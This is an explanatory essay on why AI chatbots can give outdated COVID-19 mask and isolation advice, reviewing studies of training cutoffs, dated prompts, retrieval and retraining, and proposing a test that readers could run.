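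Lost trust is the most speculative of the harms. Pew Research Center found that 79% of Americans rated public health officials' response as excellent or good in March 2020, but 54% did in September 2022 and 56% in 2024. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health poll, at least 84% of those who thought a given pandemic policy was a bad idea said one reason was that it went on too long. Advice that outlasts its purpose may therefore annoy people who already had doubts. But many other things could have lowered officials' ratings, and neither poll included questions about chatbots. Murray thought that relaxing precautions could also undermine public health by teaching people that the diseases were never so bad.

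A model could instead set out the evidence and the options and let the user choose. This suits questions like the one about the dinner, where the user knows the friend's health, the size of the room and how much the evening matters. The four experts in *TIME* had access to the same evidence and still chose different lengths of isolation, so there may be no single correct answer.

There are also good objections to this proposal. Whoever selects the evidence can steer the choice. Many people who ask how long to stay home want a number. Lori Tremmel Freeman, who heads an association of local health officials, described the new guidance to CNN as an attempt at advice that is easy to follow and "doesn't require a tremendous amount of thinking". The choice may also affect someone outside the conversation. If a guest with a cough goes to the dinner, most of the risk falls on the friend.

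That last reply seems the most serious, and a chatbot can address it without imposing a rule. It could let a healthy user decide whether to wear a mask at the supermarket, but tell a sick user plainly that the friend could be harmed and should have a say. In either case, it should directly answer questions about what the law or the CDC requires, because these are matters of fact that the user can't decide.

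### Could a model lock in the norms of 2021?

An outdated model might do more than give individual users bad advice. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, warn of "value lock-in", which means that a model could preserve the norms of one time and place and make them harder to change. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, finished the report in the summer of 2021, while many American mask rules were still in force. It does not discuss masks, but its argument can be set out in four premises:

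1. A model trained on text from a particular period absorbs the norms expressed in that text.
2. Unless its developers keep updating it, the model retains those norms while society moves on.
3. People use the model widely enough for its output to influence how they speak and act, and some of what they then write becomes training text for later models.
4. The changes that the model impedes would have been improvements.

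The fourth premise is implicit in the report's claim that lock-in "forecloses societal progress" and in its examples. People used to refer to doctors and lawyers as "he" by default and now also use "she" or "they", and gay and transgender people have reclaimed "queer", once a slur. Readers who welcome these changes will see why a model that kept the older usage would do harm.

Masks fit the first two premises reasonably well, though a model may learn what people wrote about rather than what they did. There is no sign of the influence that the third premise requires. Regular masking in stores had already fallen steeply before ChatGPT launched, and it kept falling afterwards. If chatbots trained on text from 2021 encouraged anyone to keep wearing a mask, the effect was too small to stop the decline. This is weak evidence about a future norm that changes after most people rely on chatbots.

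The mask case differs most from the report's examples on the premise about improvement. People who supported the end of masking mostly argued that the risk had fallen, not that an unmasked society was morally better. Topol and Town thought the retreat from precautions went too far. If lock-in is bad only because it blocks progress, someone who shares their view could welcome a model that kept recommending the habits of 2021.

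The argument works if we replace that premise with a weaker one, that people should be able to revise the norms they live by. *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) provides a basis for this premise. It describes norms as "dynamic equilibria" that people continually renegotiate, and treats clashes between values as a healthy sign that people are still questioning them. Its example is remote work, which many industries considered unprofessional before the pandemic and now accept. A model trained mainly on text from before COVID-19 could reinforce the old assumption.

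On this account, a model that still gives 2021 advice is at fault even if more masking would be good, because it treats an open question as settled. The same objection applies to a model that still gives 2019 advice, or to one that treats the newest norm as final. Thill's group was still trying to reverse the March 2024 change weeks after it took effect, and by 25 March its supporters had sent more than 13,000 letters to elected officials. A model that dismissed five-day isolation as outdated would have taken a side in that campaign.

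Advice that treats the majority's behaviour as everyone's, such as "nobody wears masks any more", would also exclude people. In 2024, 36% of Black, 32% of Asian and 27% of Hispanic Americans told Pew Research Center that they had worn a mask in stores at least some of the time in the past month, compared with 10% of White Americans. Weidinger and colleagues worry that a model deployed at large scale may amplify majority norms and crowd out minority views.

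Renegotiation can only partly guide what a chatbot should tell people. Wedding guests and hosts can agree on what a person with a cough owes a frail relative, but their agreement doesn't determine whether a federal order is in force or how long someone with COVID-19 remains contagious.

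## What corrects outdated pandemic advice, and how well does it work?

Even a chatbot that leaves the decision about wearing a mask to the user needs current facts about the law and official advice. Developers can add a notice about the training cutoff, put today's date in the prompt, let the model search for current pages, or train it on newer text. The notice costs almost nothing, and new training costs the most. Each remedy addresses a different cause of error, so developers may still need a cheap one after adopting an expensive one.

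### A notice that names the cutoff

In 2023, ChatGPT's answers often included a notice of how old its information was. *AI-Driven Patient Education in Chronic Kidney Disease* gives a common wording from September 2023, "based on information available up to September 2021". The notice doesn't correct the model, but it gives users a reason to check the advice. The couple planning a summer wedding in 2023 could have used it to work out that the advice on masks was nearly two years old.

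Not every chatbot warns users about the limits of its knowledge. *Evaluating the accuracy and reliability of AI chatbots* compared ChatGPT's replies with the 2021 European resuscitation guidelines. Replies from GPT-3.5 mentioned its September 2021 cutoff and recommended the latest guidelines, but those from the Bing version of GPT-4 did not explicitly mention its limits.

The cutoff date in a notice can also mislead. GPT-OSS-120B gave a cutoff two years before its knowledge ended. An accurate notice for Llama 2 would name September 2022, but the model's answers to undated questions matched 2019 best. A user who saw the 2022 date might assume that an answer about masks took the end of the state mandates into account.

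Users may also learn to skip a warning that often comes with good answers. In the kidney disease test, a nephrologist judged all 15 of GPT-3.5's answers accurate and acceptable. A more useful warning might include the date of the claim, such as "in September 2021, federal rules required masks on planes, so check whether they still do". To write that, the model would have to recognise that mask rules are likely to change.

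### Today's date in the prompt

A developer can put the date in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's question. Meta's Llama 3 models come with a line that gives the date. The date identifies which year the user means, and a model that also has its training cutoff date can work out how old its information is. But the date adds no facts about what has changed. Llama 2 still answered most questions incorrectly when given the year, even for years its training text covered.

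Models rarely change their answers about medical guidelines to fit the year named in the question. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, researchers asked models whether they agreed with recommendations from the old and new versions of guidelines, according to the latest guideline in a given year. They repeated the question for every year from 2000 to 2026. The answers should have switched in the year the guideline changed. GPT-5 switched at the right time for 3.6% of the guideline pairs, GPT-4.1 for 1.8%, and three smaller models for none.

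This test is strict because each pair needed 54 yes-or-no answers, and a few stray ones could spoil the pattern. But some of GPT-5's mistakes were consistent. For 12.7% of the pairs, it favoured the newer recommendation in every year, including years before anyone had issued it. On masks, this would give the right answer for 2023 but the wrong one for 2021.

### The year a model states and the year its verbs imply

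A model can also give the right date while the rest of its language still fits an earlier one. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured two versions of the current year in the same models. The stated year is the average of the answers a model gave when the researchers asked it for the year in ten different ways.

The implied year comes from verb tense. The researchers gave a model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability that the next word was "was" or "were" with the probability that it was "is", "are" or "will". They then changed the year and repeated the comparison. The implied year is the first year y for which:

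P(was or were | y) < P(is, are or will | y)

Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, the year implied by verb tense differed from the training cutoff by an average of 0.85 years. Cheng and colleagues' method, which relies on the wording of Wikipedia pages, was off by 2.71 years. For RedPajama, whose text ran to June 2023, verb tense gave 2021, about two years behind, and the Wikipedia method gave mid-2019, about four years behind.

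The year a model implies and the year it states come from different stages of training. The researchers studied OLMo 2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. In its smaller version, the implied year moved from 2021 to 2023 when pretraining switched to a second, more selective collection of text. Counts of years and tenses in the two collections showed a similar shift. The stated year varied widely from question to question until post-training, after which it was always 2023. When the researchers moved all the years in the post-training data by a fixed amount, the stated year moved with them.

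They then tried to update both the stated and implied years. In the main experiment, they post-trained the smaller OLMo 2 with the line "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt, then replaced 2023 with each year from 1900 to 2250. The model stated exactly the right year in 94.6% of the 351 cases, but its implied year matched in only six (1.7%).

They also tried fine-tuning on data with shifted years, and weight editing, which directly changes selected model parameters. They tested both on eight target years between 1988 and 2223.

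| Method | Effect on the stated year | Effect on the implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prompt, after training with one | Exact for 94.6% of 351 years | Exact for 1.7% |
| Dated prompt, without that training | Exact for 50.7% | Exact for 1.4% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year for all eight | Exact for one of eight |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | Exact for all eight | Exact for none |
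| Weight edit aimed at the implied year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years for all eight |

Fine-tuning brought the implied year within three years of the target for 2017, 2029 and 2041. For earlier targets, and for 2223, the implied year stayed close to 2020. No method moved the implied and stated years together. The researchers' tests of the model's inner workings suggest why. They could change the tense by altering one narrow part of the model's activity where it processes the year, but they found no consistent location for the stated year.

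Larger models had the same difficulty. The researchers tried dated prompts on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 families. The best result for the implied year was 53.3%, from a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that stated the year correctly every time. Two smaller Qwen models also did, but their implied year matched in about 1% of cases. Size didn't help consistently, since the Gemma model with 4 billion parameters did better on tense than the one with 27 billion.

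The 1.7% figure understates how well dated prompts would work in ordinary use. The test used 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, but the small model's implied year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so at most 12 targets could have matched. A chatbot usually needs to move forward by only two or three years, and very little of the test involved such small steps.

A chatbot can state the correct year and still give outdated pandemic advice, so asking it the year is almost no help in judging whether its answer on masks is current. Developers who add the date to the system prompt should test the advice itself.

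The study measured tense, not norms, so it does not show that a model with an old implied year will give outdated advice. OLMo 2's implied year of 2023 is later than the end of every state mask mandate, so failing to move it to 2026 does not necessarily affect the model's advice about masks. A model can also write "in 2025 there will be" and still give the correct end date, 2022, for the transport order.

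In one of the study's smaller tests, which is closer to advice, the researchers asked two sizes of OLMo 2 for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. Before post-training, 4% of the answers were current and 81% were real but out of date. Afterwards, 25% were current and the models declined to answer 54% of the questions. A question about the current mask rule also asks for the latest in a series, so models could plausibly give outdated advice in the same way. The researchers did not test whether putting a date in the prompt would help.

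Another test used 29 sentence openings about particular events, including "During the initial COVID-19 lockdowns, there". The models favored the past tense for every event, including the 2028 Olympics, so their choice of tense isn't evidence that they had learned the lockdowns were over.

### Giving the model current pages

Retrieval can give a model current facts, which the date alone cannot. The chatbot searches for documents and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use pages written after its training ended. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* tested GPT-4 with and without the World Health Organization's 2024 hepatitis B guidelines. Researchers wrote five cases for which these guidelines recommended different treatment from the 2015 ones. They ran the test within days of the new guidelines' release, so GPT-4 could hardly have learned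 them in training. Seven physicians rated its replies. Agreement with the new guidelines was 51% without the document and 91% with it.

The researchers in that experiment chose the document, but a chatbot normally has to decide whether to search and then find the right page. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps with 4,097 multiple-choice questions based on government web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia. All ten models could search, but they did so for anywhere from 13.5% to more than 99% of questions. Search raised accuracy by an average of 10 points, while a single automatic lookup raised it by less than one point.

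When a model got a question wrong, the researchers gave it the correct page and asked again, which eliminated nearly all the errors. On the first attempt, the model had not searched in an average of 34.5% of the failures, and in another 37.6% it had searched but missed the right page. In most of the rest, it had found the page and still answered wrongly. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78%, while five people with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 93% on a sample of the questions.

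Skipped searches may be a particular problem for federal rules and advice, such as the transport mask order and the CDC's isolation guidance. GPT-5.2 Chat ran a search for 81% of the local questions but 19% of the federal ones. Models were generally more accurate on federal questions, so skipping the search is often reasonable, but a model that is confident about an old federal rule may not run the search that would show the rule was repealed.

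A search can also return the old rule. The CDC's travel page kept the text of the transport order below a notice that it was no longer in effect. The CDC's archived questions and answers from 2024 list the five-day isolation advice under "Prior Guidance", with its replacement just below. A person reading either page can see that the old rule no longer applies, but a search tool that passes only a short extract to the model may leave out the notice or heading that shows this.

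Outdated advice can stay online after an agency removes the official page. Danish government agencies no longer host their guideline for close contacts of people with COVID-19, but copies are still on some high schools' websites, according to *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026). A search for the rule could therefore find only the outdated copies. Agencies would do better to keep the old web address and use it for a short statement that the rule has ended, and when.

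Preferring official sites would help only in part. In *CIVI*, an average of 63% to 71% of the web addresses a model cited belonged to government bodies with authority over the question, but that measure does not distinguish current pages from outdated ones.

Conflicting pages can cause errors even when a search finds the correct guideline. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* tested two research tools that let a model look up guidelines. With one, GPT-5's accuracy on current recommendations rose from 79.7% to 85.3%, but with the other it fell to 76.6%. In one failure the researchers examined, the model had retrieved the correct guideline along with other pages that may have contradicted it.

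A model may also have the right page but use only part of it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* describes tests with 1,709 changes to medical guidelines. The main results are for models given both the old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline. Qwen3-4B, a small model, reflected the change in 90.8% of its replies, gave clinically correct advice in 80.2% and included every important part of the change in 58.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the 14 models, scored 98.0%, 91.6% and 77.9% on the same measures.

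An incomplete reply about isolation might tell someone with COVID-19 to stay home until 24 hours after the fever ends but leave out the five days of precautions that follow. That advice would be current but could put others at risk. Two physicians judged 144 of 300 sampled replies incomplete, and 61 of those were also clinically wrong.

Repeating the old advice was much less common. Qwen3-4B wrongly kept outdated content in 5.9% of its replies. Telling it to prioritize the new evidence reduced this to 4.3% but made little difference to how many replies were complete. So for lapsed pandemic rules, the more serious problem is probably getting the current page to the model at all. But these models received a short, relevant extract, which is easier to use than a page of search results.

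### Training on newer text

Of these remedies, only new training changes what a model knows without a search. It can add the missing reports that a rule ended, and OLMo 2's second stage of pretraining suggests that it can also move forward the year that a model's answers imply. A smaller round of fine-tuning can also make a model use newer facts it has already learned, as *Set the Clock* showed with Llama 2.

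The old text usually stays in the collection, though. Liu and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT on messages from patients at Vanderbilt, point out that retraining updates a guideline only if enough of the text reflects the new version. The earlier example of 900 passages that say masks are required shows how much "enough" could be. If n passages report that the rule has ended, and the model simply follows the proportions, the probability that it answers "required" is:

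900 / (900 + n)

Raising the number of newer passages from 100 to 900 lowers the probability from 90% to 50%, and reaching 10% takes 8,100. People are unlikely to write nine times as much about the absence of a mask rule as they wrote about the rule. Developers could get the same result more easily by removing duplicates of the old passages, or by adding dates to them so that the model learns when each one applied. Deleting all the pandemic text would be a mistake, because the model would lose the evidence on how masks and ventilation work.

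### How do the models of 2026 answer?

A lack of newer training text no longer explains outdated mask advice from the main chatbots. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) lists a knowledge cutoff of January 2025 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and January 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Both cutoffs fall after the CDC changed its isolation advice in March 2024, and both chatbots can search the web. Their developers have probably also kept most of the text from 2020 and 2021.

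No one appears to have published a test that asks such chatbots about superseded COVID-19 guidance and counts the outdated replies. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, describes a February 2025 audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Researchers asked the chatbots ten questions in each of five categories: cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They also designed the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so the results are weak evidence of how chatbots answer ordinary questions on masks or isolation.

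The guideline studies provide indirect evidence. Without search, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation for 71% of the questions in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* and an outdated one for 15%. Newer models with search probably do better on mask mandates, because the end of the mandates was national news and most guideline changes are not, but this is a guess based on related evidence.

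Outdated replies are now more likely to concern vaccines than masks. KFF reported that in May 2025 the CDC stopped recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy pregnant people and began recommending them for healthy children only after a discussion with a clinician. The Food and Drug Administration then limited its approval of updated boosters to people who are 65 or older or have underlying conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's training text ended before these changes, so without a search it could describe only the earlier policy.

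None of these studies reports how a chatbot would advise people in a new outbreak. A model might apply the rules of 2021 to a virus that spreads differently, or make the opposite mistake and tell people that masks are optional because its newest training text describes them that way. Any new rules would come after the model's training, so good advice would depend on search, and *CIVI* shows that some models often don't search.

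### A test that a reader could run

Anyone with access to a chatbot could start to fill these gaps by asking it four questions about masks as if it were 15 February 2019, then repeating them for the same day in 2021 and 2023, and for the actual date of the test in 2026. The questions shouldn't mention COVID-19, because nobody could have asked about it in 2019.

| Question | 2019 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
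| **Law:** Does a federal rule require me to wear a mask on a flight from Chicago to Denver? | No | Yes | No |
| **Guidance:** Does the CDC recommend that healthy people wear masks in shops? | No | Yes | Only in counties where hospitals were under strain |
| **Custom:** Will most people in an American supermarket be wearing masks? | No | Yes | No |
| **Risk:** Would a good mask lower my chance of infection on a packed train? | Probably somewhat | Yes, and few people were immune | Yes, but with less at stake for most people |

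The tester would look up the 2026 answers on the day of the test, from the agencies themselves and the latest survey. The tester would ask each question in five versions, one for each of the four dates and one with no date, with search on and with search off. That makes 40 conversations, each in a new chat with memory of earlier chats turned off. The tester should score the undated version against the 2026 answers.

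Consumer chatbots may add today's date to a question without showing the user, so testing an undated question requires the developer version or a model that runs on the tester's own computer. The tester should also record whether the chatbot searched and which pages it cited, since a model with a search tool does not always use it.

Asking the same question with and without a date, and with and without search, would help identify the cause of an error. Suppose a chatbot without search answers an undated question by saying that a federal rule requires masks on flights. If adding "2026" to the question corrects the answer, the model had learned that the rule ended but did not use that fact. If only search corrects the answer, the model probably had not learned that fact or could not reproduce it. If the error appears only with search on, the cited pages may include an old copy of the mask order.

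The 2021 questions help detect a different error, which is answering "no" to the law question for every date. A model that did this would be right three times out of four, so an average score would hide that it can't tell one year from another. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each date and for law, guidance, custom and risk.

One run can reveal a glaring error, but measuring how often it happens takes repeated runs. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) offers a design to copy. The study tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 medical cases, ten times each, and found no overall improvement in the newer models. Ten runs may be too few to catch an uncommon error. If one reply in ten contains a lapsed rule, asking a question 30 times reduces the chance of missing it to about 4%.

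The tester should also record the date of each run, because a model's answers can change within months. *ChatGPT-3.5 Versus Google Bard* reports that more than two-thirds of GPT-3.5's answers to a set of pregnancy questions changed between May and August 2023.
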